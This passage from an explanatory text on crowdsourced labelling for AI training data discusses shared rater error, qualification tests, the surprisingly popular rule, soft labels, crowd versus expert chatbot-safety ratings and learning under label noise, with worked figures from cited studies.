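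Eight of the twelve then completed a new task, scoring how much information two summaries had in common. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.53, compared with 0.08 among 276 workers who had not gone through the selection. But on a sample of 50 questions, the selected workers' scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.03. The confidence interval was wide (−0.61 to 0.65), so the true correlation could be fairly strong. Language models' scores for the same sample correlated with the experts' at 0.73 or more, so the experts' scores were not just noise. The selection clearly removed a lot of random error, but there is no evidence that it removed any error that the workers shared.

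Selecting raters with a test that closely matches the task improves accuracy modestly. *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation* reports that simple voting by users of a labelling app was right on 78.2% of images, compared with 74.7% for a single dermatologist. Choosing the users who had done best on training images and weighting their votes by that accuracy added three to four percentage points.

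Tests also burden the workers who fail them. Zhang and colleagues paid $1 for the qualification task, or $2 an hour by their own figures, and 174 of the 200 workers got no further. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) compared qualifications with work quality on two language tasks and concluded that requesters could reduce this burden and still collect good data.

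Training might teach raters to notice what they miss. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked Mechanical Turk workers whether stories, news articles and recipes were written by a person or by GPT-3. Untrained workers were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and they shared a bias towards answering "human", which they did for about two-thirds of the texts when people had written only half. Clark and colleagues gave other workers one of three kinds of short training.

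| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Advice on what to look for | 52% |
| Three practice texts, with the answers explained | 55% |
| Three pairs of texts, one human and one machine | 53% |

Only the practice texts made a statistically significant difference, and the difference wasn't significant within any single type of text. They had a larger effect on what workers paid attention to. In a sample of the workers' explanations, the share of comments about content rose from 25% to 50%, while the share about matters such as grammar and style fell from 47% to 33%. Content was the better place to look because GPT-3 wrote fluently, but most workers still couldn't find the evidence there.

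Training can even add a shared error. In *The Accuracy and Reliability of Crowdsource Annotations of Digital Retinal Images* (Mitry, Zutis and colleagues, 2016), Mechanical Turk workers sorted photographs of the retina into healthy and unhealthy. One group of 20 first had to score at least 80% on 16 practice images. In the other two groups, where practice was optional, the majority was right on at least 90% of each kind of image. In the trained group, the majority was right on only 15 of the 24 healthy images (62.5%), apparently because the practice had made people too ready to see disease.

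The trained workers could still tell healthy images from unhealthy ones. Their area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the cut-off between healthy and unhealthy, was 0.94 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), compared with 0.93 for untrained workers and 0.89 for workers with Masters status. A majority vote was probably the wrong cut-off for the trained workers, and requiring a larger majority to call an image unhealthy might have corrected much of the error. A builder would need gold labels to discover this and to choose the new cut-off.

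The website may also have spread errors. After each image, it showed workers how most other users had annotated it. Such feedback teaches raters to agree with the majority, even when the majority is wrong.

### Asking raters what others will say

Prelec and colleagues proposed a method that needs no gold labels. Each rater answers the question and also predicts how other people will answer it. The method then chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than raters predicted on average. For example, if 60% of raters say "yes" but the average prediction was 75%, the method chooses "no", which got 40% of the votes against a predicted 25%.

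When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, people who think it is tend to assume that nearly everyone agrees. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others will get it wrong. Both groups therefore predict a lot of yes votes, and the actual number is lower than they predict.

To see why the rule works in general, suppose 90% of people would vote yes if yes were correct, and 60% would if no were. Raters know these two figures but not which answer is correct, so each predicts a share between 60% and 90%. The actual share will therefore be below the average prediction if no is correct and above it if yes is correct. In the earlier table, ideal raters would on average predict 81% yes votes for Philadelphia and 42% for Columbia. The actual share is 67% for both, so the rule picks the correct answer each time.

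The guarantee depends on strong assumptions:

- **Knowledge of how others vote.** Raters must have a fair idea of how the votes would split in each world. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) explains that a builder who knew these splits would not need the predictions at all, and could simply check which world matched the votes.
- **Sound reasoning.** The proof uses ideal raters, though some departures do little harm. Raters who can't predict and say 50% merely pull the result towards the majority's answer.
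- **Honesty.** *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) points out that the rule is designed for raters who do not answer strategically. Someone who wanted yes to win could predict very few yes votes.
- **Many raters with separate evidence.** The proof assumes an unlimited number of them, and some must have evidence that points to the right answer.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no judgements, where it made 21% fewer errors than majority vote.

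| Subject | Raters | Items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | Three groups at MIT and Princeton, 116 people in all | 50 | 48% fewer errors than majority vote |
| General knowledge | 39 Mechanical Turk workers | 80 | 14% fewer errors |
| Skin lesions, benign or malignant | 25 dermatologists | 80 | Higher kappa with the truth than majority vote |
| Art, worth more than $30,000 or not | 20 art professionals and 20 MIT students | 90 | Higher kappa in both groups |

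In the art price ratings, majority voting amplified a shared bias. Most works of art are cheap, so people who were unsure guessed low. The average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but the majority vote among professionals was right about such works only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to label a work "expensive" from 50% to about 25%, because raters expected few such votes.

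These results are less encouraging for crowd labelling than the overall figure suggests. The dermatologists had more than ten years' experience on average, so the skin lesion study is little evidence of how laypeople would do. Every state capital question named the state's largest city, which encourages the kind of mistake the rule can fix. Crowd workers took part only in the general knowledge study, where the gain was smallest, even though the researchers had picked questions so that the majority would be wrong on about half. These workers seem to have had little idea how others would answer, since their average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the questions, compared with 22% of the items in the other studies.

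Later tests used forecasts, where nobody yet knows the answer. *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* used Mechanical Turk workers who called themselves extremely knowledgeable about American football. Its abstract reports that the rule beat every alternative. The researchers later published a correction, and Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, describe the rule as having done worse than simple majority in that study. They ran three tests of their own, with plans that they had registered in advance:

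| Forecasts | Raters | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| | Best scorers on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 110 US election races | All Mechanical Turk workers | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| | Best scorers on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| | Workers who called themselves extremely knowledgeable | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly fans from online forums | 65.9% | 67.3% |

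The rule came out ahead among people who had shown they knew the subject, though sometimes by only two or three games or races. It did badly among those who only claimed to know the subject. This fits the theory, since the rule works by finding an informed minority, but the differences are too small to prove much.

The rule would probably do little for the medical labels, because laypeople accept low-accuracy answers almost as often as high-accuracy ones (87% against 95%). Even if raters could predict these rates, the rule would depend on detecting an acceptance rate a few points below the prediction. Measuring a rate of 87% to within four points takes about 270 raters per answer. The people who object would also need to do so because they know some medicine, rather than because they misread the answer or clicked the wrong button.

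The prediction question becomes harder when there are more options. If raters rank five answers by quality, a full prediction would need a percentage for each of the 120 possible rankings. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) therefore develops a version of the method that works with partial votes and predictions.

### What each correction costs and assumes

The table compares the three approaches for the 10,000 medical answers, based on the earlier pay rates and one minute per judgement. For the surprisingly popular rule, the figures are based on 30 raters per answer, similar to the group sizes in Prelec and colleagues' work, and another minute for each prediction.

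| Approach | Approximate cost | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Three physicians label a sample of 100 | $2,000 | The physicians are right, and the sample resembles the rest of the collection |
| Select raters with a test | $43 per rater found, at Zhang and colleagues' rates, plus expert labels for the test | Some raters do not share the error, and the test can identify them |
| Apply the surprisingly popular rule | $20,000, against $1,700 for five ordinary ratings per answer | An informed minority exists, and raters can predict how others will vote |

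Training raters adds a small cost. Clark and colleagues raised workers' pay from $1.25 to $1.75 to cover the practice texts. Training works only if a few examples can teach raters the knowledge they lack, which is plausible for a rating scale but not for medicine.

For most builders, the physicians' sample is the best place to start. It is inexpensive, and it is the only one of the three methods that measures the size of the shared error. Without it, a builder who uses a qualification test or the surprisingly popular rule would see the labels change but could not tell whether they had improved.

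## When disagreement is not error

Majority vote, the Dawid–Skene method and the corrections for shared error are all meant to find one true label per item, but some items don't have one. If six of ten raters call a joke offensive and four don't, it may be that nobody made a mistake. In that case, labelling the joke "offensive" discards four sound judgements.

### Five causes of a six-to-four split

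Suppose a patient asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a headache, and the chatbot answers yes, at the dose on the packet. The builder asks ten raters "Is this answer safe?" Six click yes and four click no. The split could have any of these causes:

| Cause | What happened | Evidence for it | Label it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless raters | Some raters misread the answer or clicked at random | They change their answers when asked again, and they miss easy items | A new vote with careful raters |
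| Ambiguous item | The patient gave no age or medical history, so raters imagined different patients | The split closes when the item includes those details | One label for each kind of patient, or a soft label if nobody has the details |
| Vague prompt | Some raters think that a "safe" answer must include a warning | The split closes when the prompt defines "safe" | New ratings under the clearer prompt |
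| Differing values | Raters agree on the risk but not on how much risk is acceptable | Careful raters keep their answers after seeing the details and the definition | The full distribution, or a rule that the builder chooses openly |
| Minority knowledge | Four raters know that ibuprofen can harm people with kidney disease | The dissenters cite a fact that experts confirm | The minority's answer |

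*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* separates ambiguity, where context is missing, from vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" has no clear definition. Dataset builders need to know which problem they have, because a better prompt fixes vagueness but doesn't supply missing context, such as a patient's age.

The vote count alone doesn't show why raters disagreed. If every item had one right answer and each of ten raters independently found it 80% of the time, about 9% of items would still split six to four. Among 10,000 items, that is more than 900 splits from random error alone. If raters known to be that accurate split this way on 3,000 items, the builder should look for another cause.

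It is especially hard to tell whether dissenting raters hold different values or know something that most raters don't, because in both cases they are careful and a clearer prompt doesn't change their minds. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania et al., 2026) describes a study of Twitter posts from Chicago in which community members marked more posts as aggressive than student annotators did. Munir and colleagues attribute this to a protective attitude towards the community, but its members may also have recognised threats that the students missed.

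Raters' written reasons can help distinguish error from disagreement. An expert can confirm a rater's claim that ibuprofen is risky with kidney disease, but not the claim that patients deserve a warning. Asking raters to predict each other's votes may also reveal an informed minority, under the strong assumptions described earlier.

### The case for keeping disagreement

Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that builders often mistake legitimate differences for noise. Plank calls these differences human label variation and avoids the word "disagreement", which implies that two views can't both hold. Attention slips still count as errors. In one of Plank's examples, a person is asked whether everything is OK and replies, "I'm just mad at my agent". Raters could reasonably take that as a yes or a no, and hiring more raters would not settle it. Plank cites earlier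 work that found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data.

Plank wants researchers to publish every rater's labels, not just the label chosen for each item. Even those labels may understate how much people differ. Munir and colleagues, who reviewed 346 papers on annotation, note that workers often report losing pay for departing from instructions, which gives them a reason to hide their opinions. A builder who wants to measure disagreement should therefore not reject work because the rater disagreed.

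Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty developed CrowdTruth, a method that uses disagreement as information about the item. It gives every possible label a score:

score of a label = votes for that label / √(sum of the squared votes for each label)

*Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of ten workers who typed keywords for a sound. Five wrote "animal", three "dog barking", two "walking", one "echo" and one "loud". CrowdTruth divides each keyword's count by the square root of the sum of the squared counts, here √40, so "animal" scores 0.79 and "dog barking" scores 0.47. Majority vote keeps only "animal", but with CrowdTruth the builder can keep every label above a chosen threshold or use the scores themselves.

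The team compared the two methods on four tasks. In the medical task, workers read 975 sentences from research abstracts, each with two terms highlighted, and chose the relations that the sentence expressed between them, such as "treat" or "cause". If seven of 15 workers choose "treat" and the other eight split evenly among four other relations, "treat" has no majority, but it scores 7/√65 = 0.87, well above the threshold of 0.6 that worked best on this task.

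The table gives F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted labels that are correct) and recall (the share of correct labels that the method accepts). A perfect score is 1.

| Task | Workers per item | CrowdTruth | Majority vote | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations in medical sentences | 15 | 0.908 | 0.847 | 0.895 |
| Events mentioned in tweets | 7 | 0.955 | 0.932 | – |
| Event words in news sentences | 15 | 0.956 | 0.544 | 0.963 |
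| Keywords for sounds | 10 | 0.843 | 0.258 | 0.450 |

On the medical task, CrowdTruth found 96% of the correct relations and majority vote 78%, but CrowdTruth also accepted more wrong ones.

These figures probably overstate CrowdTruth's advantage over majority vote. The researchers reported CrowdTruth's results at the threshold that gave the highest F1, but used a fixed cut-off of one half for majority vote. When the crowd and the experts disagreed, one of the researchers decided which label was correct. When scored against the expert labels alone, the two methods essentially tied on the medical task. The large gaps on news and sounds mostly show that majority vote works badly for open-ended answers, because half of the workers rarely choose the same word.

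The medical task also asked workers what a sentence expressed, not whether it was true, so its results don't show that disagreement among laypeople reflects medical knowledge. CrowdTruth could even discard any such knowledge, because it treats workers who constantly disagree with the rest as spammers.

### Training on soft labels

A soft label keeps the split in the simplest way. Six yes votes and four no votes become the label (0.6, 0.4), which the training program compares with the model's own probabilities. The usual measure of the mismatch is cross-entropy:

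loss = −(sum over classes of q × ln p)

Here q is the share of raters who chose a class and p is the probability the model gives that class. For the ibuprofen answer, which 60% of raters called "safe", the loss is −0.6 × ln p − 0.4 × ln(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of "safe". Training adjusts the model to make the loss as small as possible.

| Model's probability of "safe" | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
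|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.85 |

Training on the majority label pushes the model towards certainty. With the soft label, the loss is lowest at a predicted probability p of 60%, because the slope of the loss, −0.6/p + 0.4/(1 − p), is zero only there.

Training on the soft label is equivalent to training on the ten clicks separately, because the average of their ten losses is the same formula. A soft label therefore counts every click equally, including careless ones.

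Plank notes that most papers proposing such methods still tested their models against single labels. By that standard, a model that gives the ibuprofen answer a 51% chance of being safe does as well as one that gives it 99%. Measured by cross-entropy against the raters' split, where lower is better, the first model scores 0.69 and the second 1.85. In 2022, Plank considered the evidence for training directly on unaggregated labels scarce, and more promising for images than for text.

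### Modelling raters separately

Soft labels don't record who voted for what. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, observe that majority labels can contradict each other as a result. Suppose strict raters always reject an answer without a warning and lenient raters always accept it. An answer that happens to get three strict raters out of five is labeled "unsafe", while a nearly identical one that gets two is labeled "safe", even though every rater was consistent.

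Davani and colleagues train a model to predict each rater's labels separately, with most of the network shared between raters. Developers can combine the predictions at the end. On seven subjective tasks, the model matched or beat the baselines, and its uncertainty estimates followed human disagreement more closely than the usual estimates did.

Modelling every rater separately takes a lot of computation when a project has hundreds of them. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reduces the computation by grouping raters who tend to agree and modelling each group. This approach outperformed both majority vote and separate models for each rater. Pooling similar raters may also help because many crowd workers label too few items to reveal their individual habits.

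These models learn a rater's misconceptions along with the rater's values, so they do not remove shared error.

### The case for a single label

A website has to either show the ibuprofen answer or hide it, but the builder can still keep the split in ratings during training and apply a cut-off at the end. The cut-off doesn't have to be 50%. A cautious site might hide any answer that at least 20% of raters consider unsafe. Somebody has to choose and defend the cut-off, and the right one will depend on the use.

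Five ratings also give a poor estimate of how raters are split. If 60% of all possible raters would say yes, the standard error of the share in a sample of five is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 5) = 0.22, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 43 points. Only about 35% of such samples will show exactly 60%, and 32% will have a majority for no. Narrowing the margin to 10 points takes about 92 ratings per answer, which would raise the cost of rating 10,000 answers from $1,700 to about $31,000 at the crowd wage used earlier.

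This is a good reason not to rely on the split for a particular item, but a weaker reason not to train on soft labels. The random errors in soft labels tend to average out over many similar items, so a model can still learn that such answers get 60% approval. Majority labels from five votes would exaggerate that figure, because 68% of them would be yes.

Keeping the split can also make plain mistakes look like legitimate disagreement. For the low-accuracy medical answers in Shekar and colleagues' experiment, a soft label of 0.87 would describe the laypeople's judgments well but would be a poor guide to whether the answers were accurate. People can reasonably differ over what "I'm just mad at my agent" implies, but whether lung surgery treats air trapped under the skin does not depend on the rater's point of view.

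### Separating mistakes from legitimate variation

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used annotators' written explanations to separate mistakes from legitimate variation. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They wrote 1,933 explanations for their labels. Two months later, all four judged whether each label made sense given its explanation, without knowing who had written it, for a total of 7,732 judgements.

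Annotators who reject their own label on a second look probably made a mistake the first time. If they still accept several different labels for an item, each with a sensible explanation, the item probably has more than one acceptable answer. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, found the mistakes better than the other automatic methods tested, but not as well as people did.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses the same data to compare two definitions of error: departing from the consensus, and later rejecting one's own label. For a typical annotator and item, the paper's models imply about an 18% chance of departing from the consensus and a 7% chance of self-rejection. With only four annotators, the self-rejection figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 21%.

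On ambiguous items, annotators' odds of departing from the consensus were nine times as high, but their odds of rejecting their own labels were about a third lower. One would expect this if many of the minority labels on those items were legitimate. However, the researchers derived their measure of ambiguity partly from the annotations, so some of the ninefold increase may result from how they defined ambiguity.

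Chew and colleagues also propose a test for whether a task has one shared truth. Annotators judge each other's labels, and a statistical model estimates how much of the variation in approval comes from the items, from individual annotators and from pairs of annotators. If most of it comes from the items, some items are hard for everyone, and a single true label is a reasonable assumption. If certain pairs consistently approve each other's labels, they may share an interpretation that other annotators don't, and the builder should consider modelling the groups separately.

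Neither method would detect a misconception that all the annotators share, because the annotators could approve each other's labels and, two months later, still approve their own.

### When one rater accepts several answers

Raters can split six to four without disagreeing, because a single rater may consider more than one answer reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. A form that allows only one choice makes the rater pick between the reasonable answers. A form can instead ask for a response set, in which the rater ticks every answer that could reasonably apply.

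Suppose raters who accept both yes and no pick one at random when the form forces a choice. Two medical answers with very different response sets can then get the same votes:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who accept only yes | 60% | 20% |
| Raters who accept only no | 40% | 0% |
| Raters who accept both | 0% | 80% |
| Forced choices for yes | 60% | 60% |
| Response sets that include yes | 60% | 100% |

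Raters genuinely disagree about answer A, but all of them would accept a yes label for answer B. No calculation can recover this difference from the forced choices, because they provide only one number, the share of yes votes, and it takes two numbers to describe the response sets.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that recovery is possible only if the form has an option for every combination of acceptable answers. For a yes-or-no question, that means adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it when both answers are reasonable. "Maybe" should be separate from "I can't tell", which is for raters who lack the knowledge to answer.

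To see how much the lost information matters, the researchers used human ratings to choose among eight language models as raters for 11 tasks. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when the human ratings were forced choices. With response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones.

The size of that effect is uncertain because the existing human data contained only forced choices. The researchers therefore simulated the response sets, using a range of assumptions about how often a person who picked one answer would also have accepted the other. If this happened less than about 20% to 30% of the time, comparing the full distributions of forced choices worked nearly as well. In the simulations, 100 paired forced-choice and response-set ratings recovered most of the lost performance, so a builder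 could add a small response-set study to an existing collection. Ticking every acceptable answer may take raters more effort than choosing one.

### A crowd and safety experts rate the same conversations

Ratings of chatbot safety are a hard case because they depend on both expertise and values. In *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, a study led by Google researchers, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023) analysed 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Trust-and-safety experts, who typically write the guidelines for such ratings, had given each conversation one gold label. The crowd was 104 Americans of various ages and ethnic groups, each of whom rated every conversation. The researchers had excluded 19 others for suspect work.

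| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority: safe | 46% | 30% |
| Crowd majority: unsafe | 4% | 20% |

The crowd's majority disagreed with the experts on 34% of the conversations and missed 60% of those the experts considered unsafe. A shortage of raters can't be the main reason, because with 104 raters the margin of error on a vote share is less than 10 points, so adding more would change only the close votes.

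Crowd workers and experts disagree partly because the experts know the policy. In one conversation, a user talked excitedly about setting off fireworks on the Fourth of July and the chatbot joined in. The experts called it unsafe because fireworks are regulated goods, although the rules vary between American states. A rater who has never seen the policy is unlikely to choose that label. Across the collection, chance-corrected agreement between the crowd and the experts was lowest for breaches of policy-specific guidelines (0.13) and highest for political content (0.40).

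Other disagreements seem to reflect people's values, or at least what they notice. In one conversation, a user asked why Asian people are "so scrawny". The chatbot replied that it might not be the best one to ask, then asked why the user wanted to know. The experts called this unsafe because of bias, while 70 of the 104 raters called it safe. Experts cited bias about inherited attributes roughly twice as often as the crowd did.

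Wang and colleagues looked at how much the crowd's votes varied between conversations on the same topic. The votes varied relatively little on sexist conversations, which suggests that the low agreement with experts there (0.08) came from a consistent difference in judgement rather than confusion, whereas they varied widely on personal insults, where ambiguity is a more plausible explanation.

The label can also depend on who the raters are. In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot responded enthusiastically. Among Black raters, 71% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 70% of Latino, 59% of Asian and 44% of White raters. The experts also called it unsafe. Across all the conversations, however, ethnic groups differed little in their agreement with the experts (0.16 to 0.22), so changing the mix of raters would not have closed most of the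 gap between raters and experts.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the two groups have different expertise: the experts know the institution's policies, and the crowd knows from experience what people find harmful. This explanation is convincing for the fireworks and the lynching tree but less helpful for the "scrawny" conversation, where either group could be right about whether the reply was biased. The data include one gold label per conversation and nothing about the experts' backgrounds, so we cannot know whether other experts would have agreed with them.

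A builder in this position should collect two labels. People trained in the policy can decide whether a reply breaks it, and a large, varied crowd can show what share of each group finds the reply harmful. A single "unsafe" label would put the fireworks and the lynching tree in the same class, and a model trained on it could not learn that people objected to them for different reasons.

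## What a model learns from flawed labels

A model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. If raters mislabel one harmless answer in ten at random, nine in ten labels on such answers are still correct, and the model can learn the usual label instead of copying each mistake. This doesn't work when the mistakes follow a pattern that makes the wrong label the usual one for some kinds of answer.

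### Random flips and one-sided errors

Suppose a website wants a model to flag answers that break its rule against false medical claims. Take a group of answers that look alike to the model, and let η be the share of them that really break the rule. Let p₀ be the chance that raters mark an innocent answer as a violation, and p₁ the chance that they miss a real violation. The share of the group that carries the label "violation" is then:

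labelled share = (1 − p₁) × η + p₀ × (1 − η) = p₀ + (1 − p₀ − p₁) × η

Reeve and Kabán (2019), in *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise*, use this formula to work out what a model can recover from flawed labels. With enough data, a model learns the labelled share and flags an answer when that share exceeds one half.

If errors are equally likely in both directions, p₀ and p₁ are both equal to some flip rate p, and two lines show what happens to the decision boundary:

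labelled share = p + (1 − 2p) × η

labelled share − ½ = (1 − 2p) × (η − ½)

If p is below one half, 1 − 2p is positive, so the labelled share is above one half exactly when η is. The model therefore flags the same answers as it would if trained on perfect labels. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) notes the same result for two classes.

Random flips still move the model's probabilities too close to 50%. With p = 0.3, a group of answers that breaks the rule 80% of the time carries the violation label only 62% of the time. The distance from 50% shrinks to 40% of its true size, and detecting a distance that small takes at least six times as many answers (1 / 0.4² = 6.25). Neural networks also tend to memorise individual wrong labels. Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025) give this in *crowd-hpo* as the reason that noisy crowd labels make the networks less accurate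 on new items. But averaging does remove a lot of random error in practice, which is probably why the models that Kern and colleagues trained on five layouts agreed with each other more than the labels did.

One-sided errors move the boundary. Suppose raters mark 20% of innocent answers as violations and never miss a real one. The model then flags an answer when:

0.2 + 0.8 × η > 0.5, which means η > 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375

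It therefore flags any answer with more than a 37.5% true chance of breaking the rule, including many that probably don't break it. The models that Balagopalan and colleagues trained on feature labels may have flagged too many violations for a similar reason. The table gives the boundary for other error rates.

| Innocent answers marked as violations | Violations missed | The model flags an answer when its true chance is above |
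|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 20% | 0% | 37.5% |
| 0% | 20% | 62.5% |
| 40% | 0% | 16.7% |
| 5% | 87% | It never flags anything |

The last row uses the averages that Shekar and colleagues found for laypeople judging medical answers. Even when an answer is certain to be inaccurate, only 13% of raters object to it, so a model that learned these rates perfectly would approve every answer.

Errors of this kind do not change the order in which the model ranks the answers, provided that p₀ and p₁ add up to less than 1. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) shows that the best classifier for the flawed labels generally differs from the best one for the true classes, but only in its threshold. A builder who knows the error rates can correct the model by moving the threshold from ½ to ½ × (1 + p₀ − p₁). The new threshold is 60% for the raters with 20% false alarms and 9% for the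 laypeople judging medical answers. The second correction would be fragile, because all the model's predictions would lie between 5% and 13%.

Reeve and Kabán analyse a method that estimates the error rates without gold labels. It assumes that the collection includes some answers that are certainly innocent and some that are certainly violations. Among similar answers, the lowest share labelled as violations is then p₀, the rate at which innocent answers are mislabelled, and the highest is 1 − p₁, where p₁ is the rate at which violations are mislabelled. They prove that a method based on these estimates learns almost as fast as the best possible method with perfect labels, while the ordinary version may never find the right boundary, however much data it gets.

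### Errors that follow a visible feature

No single cut-off can repair labels whose error rate depends on the item itself, which *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (2016) calls non-uniform noise. Suppose raters approve medical answers at these rates:

| | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Confident tone** | 95% | 80% |
| **Cautious tone** | 70% | 30% |

A model that learned the four rates perfectly would score a confident falsehood above a cautious truth, so any cut-off that accepted the truth would also accept the falsehood. A real model would probably do worse, since tone is easier to detect in a text than accuracy. Separate cut-offs for confident and cautious answers would work in this example, but the builder would first have to know that tone affects the ratings, and could not learn this from the ratings themselves.

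If raters approve 80% of confident but inaccurate answers, more data brings the model's estimate of the approval rate closer to 80%, although the builder wanted it to be near zero. The standard error of that estimate is 4 percentage points with 100 such answers (√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100)) and 0.4 points with 10,000.

Testing the model on more ratings from the same crowd won't expose the problem, because the test labels contain the same errors. Herde and colleagues cite a proof that accuracy on flawed labels is still a reliable guide to true accuracy if errors depend only on the true class and each class gets its correct label more often than any other. They also cite evidence that such tests can mislead when errors are systematic and concentrated in particular items. Lay ratings of medical answers break the proof's second condition, because raters approve most of the inaccurate answers, and they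 probably break the first as well.

### More ratings or more items

A dataset builder with money to reduce random error can buy another rating for an item already rated or a first rating for a new item. In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) compared these options using 12 datasets with known labels. They flipped labels at random to imitate raters of a chosen accuracy, trained decision trees on the results and tested the trees on correct labels.

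When new items cost nothing beyond the rating, whether it was better to add ratings to existing items or to rate new ones depended on how accurate the raters were and how much the model still had to learn. On a mushroom dataset with 100 items and raters who were right 60% of the time, extra ratings improved the model more than extra items did. With only 50 items and raters who were right 80% of the time, extra items were better, because a few votes per item had already made the labels nearly perfect and the model had too few examples.

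Items often cost more than ratings, for instance when someone has to take the photographs. If an item costs three units and a rating costs one, an item with five ratings costs eight units and an item with one rating costs four, so a builder who buys five ratings per item gets half as many items for the same money. With raters who were right 60% of the time, a majority vote of five ratings still beat single ratings on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. A majority of five such raters is right 68% of the time, which raises the label's accuracy from 10 points above chance to 18.

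Sheng and colleagues also tested ways to choose which items should get extra ratings when every item already had three. The raters were again right 60% of the time, and the table gives the models' average accuracy across the 12 datasets.

| Where the extra ratings go | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Evenly across items | 73.7% |
| Items whose votes leave the label most uncertain | 76.4% |
| Items that the model is least sure about | 78.8% |
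| Items that score high on both kinds of uncertainty | 79.5% |

How evenly the votes split is a poor measure of a label's uncertainty. If each rater is right 60% of the time and the two classes are equally common, a vote of 600 to 400 makes the label practically certain, while a vote of 3 to 0 is wrong about 23% of the time (0.4³ / (0.4³ + 0.6³)). A rule that always re-rates the most evenly split items therefore wastes ratings on a few items and never returns to the unanimous mistakes. Sheng and colleagues instead calculated the probability, given the votes, that most raters would favour the other label. This probability is about 31% for a vote of 2 to 1, 6% for 3 to 0 and almost zero for 600 to 400.

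The simulated raters made independent errors, but Sheng and colleagues expected real raters to make mistakes on the same items more often, which would make extra ratings of an item less useful. The company with the medical answers can also generate new answers at almost no cost, so it would probably do better to spread its ratings over more answers and collect several ratings only on a sample, to measure agreement.

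### Learning from separate ratings

A vote of five to nil and a vote of three to two produce the same majority label. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, calculated what a model loses when it trains on that label instead of the separate ratings. In their basic theory, all raters draw the boundary between the classes in the same place and disagree most about items near it. With n items and m ratings per item, the variance of the model's estimate of the boundary shrinks roughly in proportion to:

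- 1 / (n × m) with separate ratings
- 1 / (n × √m) with majority labels

Increasing the number of ratings per item from five to 20 therefore cuts the variance to a quarter if the ratings are kept separate, but only to a half if they are combined into majority labels. The first formula also implies that five separate ratings on each of 10,000 items are about as useful as one rating on each of 50,000. The decision trees in the mushroom experiment gained more from repeated ratings than the formula implies, perhaps because trees fit individual wrong labels more easily than the simple linear models in the theory do.

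Majority labels also make a model overconfident, and in this theory the overconfidence grows with the number of ratings per item.

The advantage of separate ratings depends on describing rater behavior well. If the model assumes the wrong relationship between an item's features and the votes, extra ratings per item stop reducing the variance. Models trained on majority labels keep improving with extra ratings, at their slower rate, so Cheng and colleagues see a practical case for majority labels when nobody can model the raters well.

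Cheng and colleagues' experiments mostly favoured training on separate ratings over majority labels. One used 108 photos of two similar species of blue bird, with 39 ratings of each from Mechanical Turk workers. The model trained on separate ratings was more accurate and better calibrated. The second used 10,000 small photos with about 50 ratings each. The method hardly mattered there because raters were unanimous on more than 80% of the photos, but separate ratings did better on the 441 most contested ones. In both experiments, they scored the models against workers' ratings of other photos, not the true class. The results show that separate ratings help a model predict what workers will say, which would include any mistakes the workers share.

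Other methods try to separate the truth from the raters' habits during training. A neural network predicts the true class of each item, and a confusion matrix for each rater converts that prediction into the answer the rater is likely to give:

P(rater says j) = sum over classes k of P(true class is k) × P(rater says j when the true class is k)

Training adjusts the network and the matrices together until they fit the ratings. Suppose the network gives a medical answer a 50% chance of being accurate, and the rater approves 95% of accurate answers and 87% of inaccurate ones. The formula gives a 91% chance of approval, so an actual approval hardly changes the network's estimate. Unlike the Dawid–Skene method, this approach uses the content of the items, so it can learn about a rater even when nobody else has rated the same items. But it also relies on the raters being right often enough to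 show which class is which.

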